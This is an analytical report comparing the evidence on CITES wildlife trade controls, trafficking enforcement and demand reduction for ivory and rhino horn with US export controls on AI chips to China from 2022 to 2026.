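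Nearly all the gain came from countries with what Heid and Márquez-Ramos call strong enforcement. Populations there were about 22 per cent larger 16 to 20 years after listing and about 66 per cent larger after more than 20 years. Heid and Márquez-Ramos found no clear benefit overall in other countries.

These figures compare listed populations with comparable unlisted ones, so a listed population can shrink and still count as larger. If the unlisted populations fell from 1,000 animals to 500, a listed one that fell from 1,000 to 830 would count as 66 per cent larger.

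Bans under Appendix I and regulated trade under Appendix II had effects of similar size. The benefit appeared after 6 to 10 years for Appendix II and after 16 to 20 years for Appendix I. However, much of the evidence for Appendix I came from species that had been on both lists, and the estimate became imprecise without them. Heid and Márquez-Ramos conclude that the long debate over bans versus sustainable trade is partly misguided, because enforcement matters more than the choice of list.

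Large animals were an exception, since listing helped them even where enforcement was weak. Heid and Márquez-Ramos suggest that customs officers can recognise products from elephants, rhinos and whales more easily, and that governments with few resources spend them on the animals foreigners care about most. That spending could go to rangers and parks as well as border checks, so the result does not prove that easy recognition is the reason.

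### Enforcement or good government?

The main result held in several tests. Listed and unlisted species followed similar trends before 1975, so the listed ones were not already recovering. Members are more likely to list a species after a recent decline, which should make the estimated benefit too small. The results also barely changed when Heid and Márquez-Ramos excluded elephants, sharks, turtles and whales, whose listings are especially political.

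When Heid and Márquez-Ramos restricted the comparison to species with similar characteristics, the average benefit of listing shrank and was no longer statistically significant, though the difference between strong and weak enforcement remained. In a sample of only threatened species, the benefits were clearest in rich countries.

The measure of enforcement is the weakest part of the study. It comes from the CITES review of national laws, so a country counts as a strong enforcer if its legislation passes all four tests, whether or not its officials inspect shipments. The grades come from a single list, prepared for the 2016 conference, so a country that passed its laws in 2010 counts as a strong enforcer in 1985 if it was already a member. Most members' laws were inadequate in 1993, so this probably affects many countries.

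Countries with good wildlife laws also tend to be rich and to have little corruption. Heid and Márquez-Ramos put income, corruption and enforcement into the same equation and found no clear separate effect for any of them. They acknowledge that they cannot easily say which one is responsible.

National conservation laws could also explain part of the gain. The US Endangered Species Act carries out CITES rules but also protects the habitat of listed animals. If Congress protected an animal's habitat around the time CITES restricted its trade, the study's estimate of CITES's effect could include the effect of habitat protection. Heid and Márquez-Ramos tried to account for national protection by using Appendix III, where countries list species they already protect at home. But many countries protect species without listing them there, so this approach misses much of that protection.

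The study gives good evidence that listed species do better in well-governed countries. It is much weaker evidence that border checks are the reason.

### Logging and armed conflict in weak states

If controls work only in some countries, hunters and loggers may move to the others. Pincus (2025), in *Wildlife and Conflict*, tested this in Africa by comparing satellite records of forest loss with maps of where CITES-listed trees probably grow. After CITES restricted trade in a group of trees, harvesting fell in countries with capable governments and rose in those with weak ones. Total forest loss in the areas where these trees grow still fell, so the controls protected trees overall. These figures are estimates because the satellites cannot identify the species of a felled tree.

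Pincus then compared the restrictions with records of armed conflict around the world. After a restriction began, the probability of conflict in an affected habitat rose by about 2.6 percentage points for animals and 3.5 for trees, or 35 and 46 per cent above the usual risk. Most of the extra conflict linked to trees was in weak states. The proposed explanation is that valuable timber gives militias and rebels money to fight. After CITES listed rosewood in 2016, armed groups in areas likely to profit from it fought further from their previous battlefields and were more likely to gain territory.

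In northern Mozambique, for example, an insurgency began in 2017, and a government report said the insurgents were using the illegal timber trade to finance violence. Insurgencies have many causes, so this case alone proves little, but it fits the wider pattern. Pincus calls the rosewood listing a ban, although it was under Appendix II, which allows trade with permits. If even permit rules can push logging into weak states, replacing bans with regulated trade may not prevent that shift.

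The ivory results are harder to accept. Pincus estimates that CITES's two legal sales reduced conflict in elephant habitats by 23 per cent because they lowered ivory prices. But a study by Do, Levchenko and Ma found no marked change in ivory prices in 2008.

Pincus proposes restricting trade only in countries with strong institutions and small remaining stocks, so that prices rise less and fewer loggers move. But this would create an obvious loophole, because traders could claim that timber cut elsewhere came from the exempt countries. Pincus also suggests helping poor countries build the capacity to enforce the rules, which is slower but avoids that loophole. Brazil's experience supports this approach. Chimeli and Soares found that illegal mahogany exports rose after the country banned the trade in 2001, then fell when monitoring improved.

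### Catching couriers or organisers

In October 2023, police and customs officers from 133 countries made more than 2,000 seizures in a month-long operation. But losing a shipment may not hurt a trafficker much. UNODC estimates that international ivory traffickers took in $38 million to $60 million a year between 2016 and 2018, while the runners and brokers who supplied them took in $7 million to $11 million. The traffickers therefore paid roughly a fifth of the sale price for their ivory.

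At those prices, smuggling stays profitable on average until officers catch about four shipments in five, assuming traffickers lose only the goods and ignoring transport and bribes. No customs service is likely to catch that many. A prison sentence would lower the break-even point, but only if it falls on the person who makes the profit. UNODC reports that police more often arrest low-level offenders, whom the organisers then replace. Poachers received only about 2 or 3 per cent of the illegal income from ivory.

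One organiser, whom UNODC interviewed in an Indonesian prison, had traded orangutans, cockatoos and other Indonesian animals for big cats. He found buyers and sellers through social media and had informants and corrupt officials at airports and seaports. Two runners handled the exchanges, so he never touched an animal. He estimated that he had arranged 11 to 20 deals before his arrest. He might have lost a runner and some birds in an airport search, but he described his network as his capital.

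To reach someone like this, investigators have to start from a seizure or a tip and work outwards through phone records, bank transfers and company ownership, often in several countries. This is slower than searching luggage and produces fewer cases. Heavier penalties can help. Offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years count as serious crimes under the UN convention on organised crime, which makes it easier for governments to share evidence. UNODC found that 86 countries have such penalties for wildlife trafficking. Corruption laws often give investigators stronger powers, but prosecutors rarely use them in wildlife cases.

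Ivory and rhino horn offer some evidence that this approach works. Over roughly the past decade, poaching, seizures and prices have fallen for both products, and UNODC partly credits the prosecution of major traffickers. Governments also closed markets and tried to discourage buyers in the same period. The fall in prices suggests that weaker demand played a large part, because enforcement that only made supply scarcer should have pushed prices up.

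Few studies compare trafficking before and after an investigation, so it is hard to say how much governments should spend on detectives rather than port inspectors. Investigations probably achieve most where a few people control the money and contacts, as in the large ivory shipments. They achieve less in trades with many small, loosely connected dealers, where someone else can soon take over an arrested dealer's business.

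## Changes in what wildlife buyers want, 1990s to 2026

When a dealer is arrested, someone else can easily take over the business because the customers are still there. Governments and conservation groups have therefore tried to reduce demand as well as supply, especially for rhino horn and ivory, whose largest markets are in East Asia. They have had some success, though it is often hard to tell whether customers have stopped buying or only say they have.

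### How demand falls and grows

People usually buy less of a product when its price rises, but economists say demand has fallen only when people want less of it at the same price. This may happen because fashions change, as they did with feathered hats, or because people become ashamed to own the product. A better substitute may also appear, such as synthetic piano keys, which don't yellow as ivory ones do. Lower incomes reduce demand for luxuries. Closing legal shops makes a product harder to find and shows buyers that the government disapproves of it.

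Prices and sales together help to distinguish a change in demand from a shortage. If smugglers bring in less horn, its price should rise and sales should fall. If buyers lose interest, both should fall. If both rise, demand is growing.

Buyers' sensitivity to price matters because a shortage can make traffickers richer. For example, enforcement might cut supply by 10 per cent. If a 10 per cent price rise reduces sales by only 5 per cent, the price goes up by about 20 per cent and buyers spend 8 per cent more in total. If the same price rise reduces sales by 20 per cent, the price goes up by only about 5 per cent and total spending falls. *How illegal wildlife trade adheres to and defies conventional market behavior* (Midgette and Gore, 2026) cites research suggesting that buyers of ivory and rhino horn respond very little to price.

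Scarcity can also make a product more attractive. Hunters normally give up on a species before they kill the last one, because the remaining animals cost too much to find. Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues (2006), in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction*, argued that this protection can fail when buyers prize rarity. For example, if finding one of the last 100 animals costs a hunter $3,000, the hunting stops if buyers pay $2,000 but continues if collectors pay $5,000 because so few are left. The next animal is then worth even more.

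Midgette and Gore suspect that something similar is happening with succulents. Critically endangered species sell for three to five times as much as less threatened ones. But rare plants would probably cost more even if buyers didn't care about rarity, because sellers have fewer of them.

### Rhino horn prices after 1977

CITES members moved the black rhino to Appendix I in 1977, two years after listing the other rhino species there. Critics of trade bans often cite what happened next. The Wire Science reports a tenfold rise in the price of rhino horn over two years. Official import statistics from Japan and South Korea show a smaller but still very steep rise:

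| Year | Japan: average price per kg | Japan: imports | South Korea: average price per kg | South Korea: imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | $75 | 823 kg | $49 | 277 kg |
| 1977 | $116 | 561 kg | $172 | 307 kg |
| 1978 | $308 | 853 kg | $284 | 51 kg |
| 1979 | $341 | 357 kg | $355 | 318 kg |

Between 1976 and 1978, the price of horn roughly quadrupled in Japan and rose almost sixfold in South Korea. Prices changed differently in other markets, and importers may have declared false values or smuggled horn in. In *Does CITES work?*, 't Sas-Rolfes (1997) reports a much larger increase in Taiwan, from $17 a kilogram in 1977 to $477 in 1980. He blames the listings for the higher prices, which he says encouraged poaching and speculative stockpiling.

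The price of rhino horn was already rising before the ban, which probably made the rise steeper. Parker and Martin (1979), in *Trade in African Rhino Horn*, found that the price in Kenya rose more than fivefold between 1969 and 1976. Japan did not join CITES until 1980 and South Korea was still outside the treaty, so importers in both countries could keep buying legally. The ban could raise their costs only by restricting exports from other countries.

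Demand also seems to have been growing, because imports rose even as prices did. Japan imported slightly more horn in 1978 than in 1976, at four times the price, and South Korea imported more in 1979 than in 1976, at seven times the price. South Korean incomes were rising quickly, which would have increased demand without any ban. But if some importers were stockpiling because they expected a shortage, the ban was partly responsible for the extra demand. Japanese traders did prepare for their own country's ban, importing 763 kilograms between January and August 1980 and then stopping.

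### Taiwan's campaign against rhino horn

Taiwan banned rhino horn imports and exports in 1985. *Taiwanese connection* reports on a return visit in July 1988, when traders and pharmacists said that the government had made almost no effort to enforce the ban or promote substitutes. Prices had risen sharply because demand had grown. Horn from Asian rhinos, which Taiwanese buyers considered better medicine than African horn, cost more than $40,000 a kilogram.

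*Profligate spending exploits wildlife in Taiwan* reports a later survey, which found that medicine shops had less than half as much African horn as in 1988. The horn's average retail price in Taipei had fallen by $439 a kilogram. Stocks and prices both fell, so buyers had probably lost interest, though shopkeepers may also have hidden some of the horn.

Demand for Asian horn was still growing. Wealthy buyers were paying $45,000 a kilogram wholesale, partly as an investment, expecting the price to rise as rhinos became rarer. These investors did not need to value rarity themselves if they thought someone else would pay for it later.

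The government then acted more forcefully. Under threat of American trade sanctions, it banned sales in 1992, and its health ministry commissioned trials of whether rhino horn worked as a medicine, according to Ellis (2013). In these double-blind trials, neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the horn. The trials were an unusual way to discourage buyers, because they tested people's reason for buying horn instead of asking them to care about rhinos.

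It is hard to say how much the campaign reduced purchases, because dealers had good reason to hide horn after 1992 and shop counts were no longer reliable. 't Sas-Rolfes believed that the new laws in Asian countries had mainly driven the trade underground. Black rhinos were increasing in South Africa, Namibia and Kenya by the mid-1990s, but he gave more credit to park guards. By 2013 Ellis was describing another surge in Asian demand.

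### China closes its ivory shops

On 30 December 2016 the Chinese government announced that it would end the commercial processing and sale of ivory within a year. China was then the largest market for both legal and illegal ivory. The notice, translated in the Wildlife Conservation Society's *China Announcement of Domestic Ivory Ban in 2017 English Translation* (2017), set out a phased closure. TRAFFIC (2016) welcomed the plan and later recorded that 12 of the 34 licensed factories and 55 of the 143 licensed shops closed in the first stage, on 31 March 2017. The rest had to close by the end of the year.

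The ban still let museums display ivory and families pass on pieces they owned lawfully. The government could also approve auctions of historical relics after experts had verified them, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China to ban all sales and processing of ivory* (2016).

Prices had fallen a long way before the last shops closed. Midgette and Gore cite estimates of the Chinese wholesale price of $2,572 a kilogram in 2014, $1,000 in 2017 and $1,500 in 2020. The announcement could explain part of the fall, because dealers would pay less for stock they would soon be unable to sell openly. The later rise seems inconsistent with steadily falling demand, but smugglers may have been charging more for the added risk. With only three estimates, some of these changes may also be noise.

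Poachers earned less too, with the price they received in Kenya falling from about $190 a kilogram in 2014 to $52 in 2018. If poachers respond to prices as weakly as Do, Levchenko and colleagues estimated, that fall would reduce poaching by about 40 per cent. Poachers killed roughly 20,000 African elephants in 2015, and Midgette and Gore cite a UN estimate of about 10,000 a year before 2020. The two totals may not be strictly comparable, but they are consistent with weaker demand reducing poaching.

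Midgette and Gore are more doubtful. They see little evidence that poaching follows prices, and they suspect that a moderate fall in demand may barely affect poachers, who receive only a small part of the final price. The Kenyan figures suggest that a large fall does affect them. But the closure cannot explain the whole decline in poaching, because the share of elephant carcasses that came from illegal killing had already stopped rising after 2011.

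### What ivory buyers told surveys

Each year, GlobeScan surveyed about 2,000 people in 15 Chinese cities for WWF, asking whether they had bought ivory, or anything made of it, for themselves or someone else in the past 12 months. In 2017, before the full ban, 31 per cent said yes. A year later 14 per cent did, according to 3BL Media's *New Studies Show Progress Against Ivory Trade, Thanks to China Ban*. GlobeScan's *Significant Drop in Ivory Consumption Shows Potency of Governmental Action* (2021) reports a share of 12 per cent in 2020. Despite its title, WWF's *Consumer demand for elephant ivory remains in decline* records an increase to 15 per cent in 2021.

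After 2017, survey respondents who said they had bought were usually admitting to an illegal purchase. If a third of buyers denied buying in 2018, the true share was 21 per cent. That would still be a substantial fall from 31 per cent, but much smaller than the survey shows.

The survey answers also imply a surprising number of buyers. If the 15 cities had 100 million adults in total, 12 per cent would be 12 million buyers a year. The UN estimate implies that about 100 tonnes of newly poached ivory escaped seizure each year, which would be about eight grams per buyer if all of it had gone to them. Many must have bought tiny trinkets, older pieces or imitations, so the survey is a poor guide to how much ivory people bought.

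The share of people who intended to buy ivory also fell, from 43 per cent before the ban to 19 per cent in 2020, according to WWF's *Demand for elephant ivory in China drops to lowest level*. When interviewers reminded people of the ban, those figures dropped to 18 and 8 per cent. The reminder may have changed some people's minds, but some may also have given the answer they thought the interviewer wanted.

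Other evidence is mixed on whether sales moved elsewhere. New ivory advertisements fell by 26.6 per cent on the websites that researchers monitored and by 10.6 per cent on social media. Sellers may have moved to private groups or started using code words, so the real fall was probably smaller. In 2018 people who regularly travelled outside mainland China were more likely than before the ban to say they would buy ivory. They could still find it in shops in neighbouring countries such as Laos and Vietnam. Their answers do not show how much they bought there, but the ban had less effect on people who could shop abroad.

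Many people had also stopped buying before the shops closed. 3BL Media's *Consumers in China Widely Support Upcoming Ivory Ban* (2017) reports that more than half of past buyers had already given up ivory, most of them in the previous three years. Only 19 per cent of people could recall any ivory rules unprompted. Years of publicity about poaching may have reduced demand. The government's campaign against corruption may have too, because it discouraged expensive gifts and buyers often gave ivory as a present. The closure probably sped up a change in taste already under way.

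### Water bugs and salamanders in Japan

A ban can also turn buyers towards a similar animal that is still legal to sell. Kubo, Mieno and colleagues tested this in 2025 in *Banning Wildlife Trade Can Boost the Unregulated Trade of Threatened Species*, using 11 years of sales from Yahoo! Auction, Japan's leading auction website. Unlike surveys, online sales records show what people actually bought.

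In February 2020 the Japanese government banned commercial trade in three threatened species: the giant water bug, the Tokyo salamander and a small freshwater fish called the golden venus chub. Kubo and colleagues found only two sales of these species on the site after the ban began.

For each banned species, the team chose three legal ones that buyers might want instead. The substitutes for the water bug either sold under the same Japanese name or appeared in related Google searches. The other two species had no such matches, so the team chose close relatives. They then compared sales of the substitutes with sales of other animals in the same auction categories.

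A simple comparison could mislead, because the substitutes might already have been growing more popular. The team therefore gave more weight to some of the other animals and some earlier years, so that the weighted group had followed the same trend as the substitutes before the ban. In simplified form, their estimate is

effect = change in sales of substitutes − change in sales of the weighted comparison group

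If quarterly sales of a substitute rose from 20 to 45 while the comparison group's rose from 20 to 27, the effect would be 18 extra sales a quarter (25 − 7). The team left out the last quarter before the ban, when the government announced the ban and the average price of a giant water bug jumped to $117, compared with about $33 over the whole pre-ban period.

The table gives the extra sales per substitute species in each quarter, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

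| Banned species | Using one year after the ban | Using two years after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Giant water bug | 17.5 (14.0 to 21.1) | 22.0 (17.6 to 26.4) |
| Tokyo salamander | 10.1 (2.7 to 17.4) | 3.6 (−17.1 to 24.2) |
| Golden venus chub | 6.2 (0.1 to 12.3) | 6.2 (−2.2 to 14.6) |

Sales of all three groups of substitutes rose in the first year. Kubo and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted beyond that year only for water bugs. The evidence that it ended is clearer for salamanders than for fish, because the estimate for fish stayed the same but became less certain.

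The water bug result is the most convincing. Three substitutes with 17.5 extra sales each per quarter make about 210 extra sales a year. The site had sold an average of about 340 giant water bugs a year before the ban, so many of the old customers could have switched. For salamanders, the same calculation gives about 121 extra sales a year, but the site had sold an average of only 34 Tokyo salamanders a year. Displaced buyers can hardly account for all the extra sales unless each bought several animals. The lower end of the interval, about 33 extra sales, would fit much better.

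The COVID-19 pandemic began at almost the same time and may have changed people's interest in pets. The team argues that it should have affected the substitutes and the comparison animals alike, which is plausible but hard to check.

One of the water bug substitutes, a diving beetle, was also threatened, and the government banned commercial trade in it in January 2023. Kubo and colleagues warn that each ban could push buyers towards the next unprotected species. Midgette and Gore describe a similar sequence in Asian medicine, in which traders replaced tiger bone with lion bone and later turned to jaguars.

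### Does the law change what people want?

Some researchers think a ban can succeed in the long term only if demand falls. 't Sas-Rolfes argues that the 1989 ivory ban worked in Europe and North America because publicity about it destroyed demand there, while markets in East Asia survived. But much of the news coverage was about the vote to ban ivory, so the ban itself was partly responsible for the publicity.

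Others think prohibition itself changes people's attitudes. Mark Jones and Alice Stroud of Born Free told Knowable Magazine that legal trade removes the stigma of buying wildlife. Experiments that asked rhino horn users in Vietnam to choose between hypothetical products give this some support. Legality, prestige and origin influenced their choices more than price did, according to Midgette and Gore. However, the experiments recorded only what people said they would buy.

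The cases suggest that a law reduces demand only under certain conditions. The government hardly enforced Taiwan's 1985 ban, so it did not reduce demand. China's closure of its legal ivory market removed licensed shops from city streets and gave people a reason to refuse ivory as a gift, at a time when many were already losing interest. A law is less likely to discourage collectors who want something rare or patients who believe in a medicine, and these buyers need a substitute they will accept.

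Kubo and colleagues recommend reducing demand before a ban begins and steering buyers towards sustainable sources, such as well-run breeding farms. That could limit the harm to similar species. But campaigns can take years, and an early announcement gives traders time to sell as many animals as they can. If a species is in immediate danger, it makes more sense to ban the trade first and reduce demand afterwards.

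## AI chips, 2022 to 2026: what is listed and who may buy

When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of AI chips in October 2022, it listed them by performance, and Nvidia soon redesigned its chips to fall just outside the list. Wildlife traders don't have this option, because they can lie about an animal's species but can't change it. BIS has had to revise its list several times since.

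The United States has also kept changing the rules on who may buy. China has remained the main target. The Trump administration blocked one chip and then allowed it again, approved large sales of a more powerful one, and in November 2026 restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### The performance limits

The 2022 rule used two measurements. One is a processing score, which is how many trillion calculations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The other is how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

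Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

312 × 16 = 4,992

The processing-performance limit was 4,800. The A100 also exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit given in *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a guide to the rule by the law firm Arent Fox. A chip was listed only if it reached both limits, so the A100 narrowly qualified for listing. The licence requirement applied only to China, and BIS would normally refuse applications.

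Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was a similarly modified version of the H100. Nvidia could legally sell both without a licence, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange limit and listed every data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800. It also listed chips scoring 1,600 or more if their density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was at least 5.92. Without a density limit, a company could have sold many small chips that each scored below 4,800 but were powerful together.

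A second category covered somewhat weaker chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter, it included those with a score of 2,400 and a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 and a density of 3.2. BIS explained that some chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training AI with military applications.

| Chip | Processing score | Data exchange (GB per second) | Density | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
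|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Listed | Listed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not listed | Listed |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Listed | Listed |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | Not listed | Listed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not listed | Not listed |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 limits. Its score is 32 points below the threshold for one part of the second category, and its density is below the threshold for the other. It has 15 per cent of the H100's processing power, which makes it a poor chip for training. But using a trained model to answer questions requires reading its weights from memory repeatedly, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. The limits did not cover memory speed, so Chinese companies could lawfully buy a good chip for running models.

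### Orders placed before the rules changed

Chinese companies expected tighter limits and ordered early. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for 100,000 A800s due that year, and the rest was for chips due in 2024.

BIS released its new rule on 17 October 2023 and planned to apply the chip limits a month later. On 23 October, it told Nvidia to apply them immediately to most of its data-centre chips. Nvidia could no longer fill most of the 2024 orders without a licence. China and a few other restricted markets had provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but China provided only about 5 per cent in the quarter that ended in January 2024.

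Something similar happened with the H20. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of them in its fiscal quarter when the US government stopped the trade in April.

Both episodes resemble the rush to export reptiles before a CITES ban, but the chip buyers got fewer of the goods they wanted. A tortoise dealer can pay collectors to bring in more animals within weeks. An advanced chip takes months to make, and other customers compete for the same factories, so suppliers cannot quickly fill a surge in orders. BIS also gave short notice of its controls, which blocked much of what was still on order.

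### Country tiers and the H20

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. Most other countries each faced a cap of about 50,000 H100s over three years, though trusted companies had ways to buy more. The rule also covered some model weights.

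The caps never limited any sales. Companies had until 15 May to comply. After protests from the industry and American allies, BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally withdrew most of it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The H20 restriction had a much larger effect. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with similar memory or data-exchange speeds. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and materials it could no longer use, and sold no H20s to customers in China in the next quarter.

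In July the administration promised to grant licences after all, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. By then the Chinese government was discouraging purchases, citing security risks in the chips. The American restriction had stopped a trade worth billions of dollars within days, and large orders did not return after it was lifted. H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call.

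### Licensed sales of the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds (ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026)). The H200 has the same processing score as the H100, more than six times the H20's, and has faster memory than the H100. Because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, Nvidia sent the chips through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect the money as an import tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

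A BIS rule of January 2026 replaced the usual refusal with case-by-case review for chips scoring below 21,000, provided their memory was not too fast. The H200 met these limits, but Nvidia's newer B200, which scores about 36,000, did not. Sellers also had to show that exports would not delay American orders, and a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

In late February a US official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. In July Kessler told Congress that "very few" of the chips had been shipped.

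In November, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that companies had applied to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved about 879,000, including AMD's equivalent of the H200. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that 150,000 of the approved chips were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, and that several large Chinese internet companies eventually received about 10,000 H200s each.

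Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China between August and October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was about 2 per cent of its total revenue of $115.8 billion and roughly half of what it had earned from the H20 in early 2025. If each chip cost $30,000, Nvidia sold about 80,000, or 9 per cent of the number BIS had approved.

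On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, either by buying it for a foreign subsidiary or by renting it over the internet. Since October 2023 American rules have required a licence to sell listed chips to companies with headquarters in China, including their subsidiaries in other countries. BIS issued further guidance on these subsidiaries in May 2026. But a company that rents computing time never takes delivery of a chip, so a control on deliveries may not cover it.

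At a hearing on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

BIS tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who sends listed chips to a data centre, in any country, now needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Computing is significant if the chips' processing scores add up to more than 12 million. For H100s, that is

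12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

A company can still do useful work below that limit. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which 758 H800s running continuously could supply in about five months. Developers could also rent smaller amounts from several providers. BIS partly anticipated this by adding together data centres that operate as a single network, but it still counts unconnected ones separately.

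Data centres that already provided more than the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. They could use that time to sell their Chinese customers as much computing as their fixed number of chips allows. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made contestable claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal, which may worry companies that relied on a different reading of the rules.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary judged that these countries carry a higher than normal risk of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on sales or rentals.

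### Chip lists and CITES lists

BIS can act much faster than CITES. Traders get at least 240 days' warning of a CITES ban. BIS made its 2022 rule public on 7 October and applied the chip limits two weeks later. It filed the November 2026 rule three days before the rule took effect.

BIS saves time by asking for comments after a rule is in force. In 2022 it argued that the threat from China was too urgent for the usual procedure, according to Wiley's *New Export Control Rules Target China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* (2022). It can also impose a control by writing privately to a single company, as it did with the H20. Both methods leave little time to trade before a control takes effect, though buyers can still guess that one is coming.

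The disadvantage is that outsiders have trouble checking BIS's decisions. CITES publishes its proposals, the expert assessments of them and the trade records its members submit, but American licence decisions are normally confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the November release the most detailed yet under the 2018 export control law. Until then, the public could not compare approvals with shipments. The records also show that Nvidia asked to use intermediaries that the committee suspects are smuggling fronts.

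CITES lists look-alike species because customs officers may confuse them with the species it aims to protect. BIS added the density limit to cover chips that look nothing like a listed chip but could do the same work. In both systems, a wider list brings more harmless goods under control.

Another American rule puts the burden of proof on the companies that make and package chips. If a designer lacks US approval, these companies must presume that its advanced chips are listed data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways they can do so. Congress put a similar burden on feather dealers in 1922, requiring them to prove that their stock was legal.

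CITES members vote on each listing, and a ban needs two-thirds of their votes, but no other country votes on the American chip list. The United States can still demand licences for chips made in Taiwan, because its law covers some goods that foreign factories make with American technology. But it cannot order Malaysian customs officers to search for the chips. Malaysia and Singapore did not agree to the November rule, and both earn money from data centres.

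A single government can also reverse itself easily. The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, then allowed them again about three months later. Chinese companies have good reason to doubt that an American licence will last, which makes a domestic supplier more attractive. A CITES listing is slow to adopt, but removing it also requires two-thirds of the members to agree.

### The Cold War export committee

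From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc and China through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It eventually had 17 members, including most of NATO plus Japan and Australia. The members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial technology. They listed computers by processing speed and raised the limits as ordinary machines improved.

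CoCom resembles the chip controls more closely than CITES does. CoCom's members were suppliers trying to keep technology from rivals, and they did not need the rivals' consent. CITES has to include both buyers and sellers because almost any country can supply wildlife.

But CoCom depended on each member to police its own companies. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, and the sales did not become public until 1987. CoCom also did not have to deal with buyers renting computing power over the internet, as they can now do with AI chips. Even a revived CoCom would need the cooperation of the countries that host data centres, and several of those want to stay on good terms with both China and the United States.

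### For and against selling to China

Supporters of a ban argue that computing power has military uses and that American companies should not supply a rival's army. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants the United States to sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that more than 30 per cent of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon considers linked to the Chinese military. The figure covers approvals, not deliveries, and Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had cleared their licences. Still, a licensing system that depends on knowing the buyer is weaker if the government can change its view of a buyer after the chips have left.

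Huang argues that giving up the Chinese market harms the United States. Restrictions could help Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, build a protected market at home, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Licensed sales would keep Chinese developers using American hardware and software, and the revenue would pay for research. The government can also set conditions on a licensed buyer, but not on someone who buys from a smuggler.

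Licensed chips might also take business from smugglers, as supporters of the ivory sales hoped legal tusks would take it from poachers. In the same model, if supply and demand respond equally to price, 100 licensed chips replace 50 smuggled ones. That would be a success for ivory because fewer elephants would die, but China would still end up with 50 more chips than before. Undercutting smugglers is therefore a weak reason for licensed sales if the aim is to limit China's total computing power.

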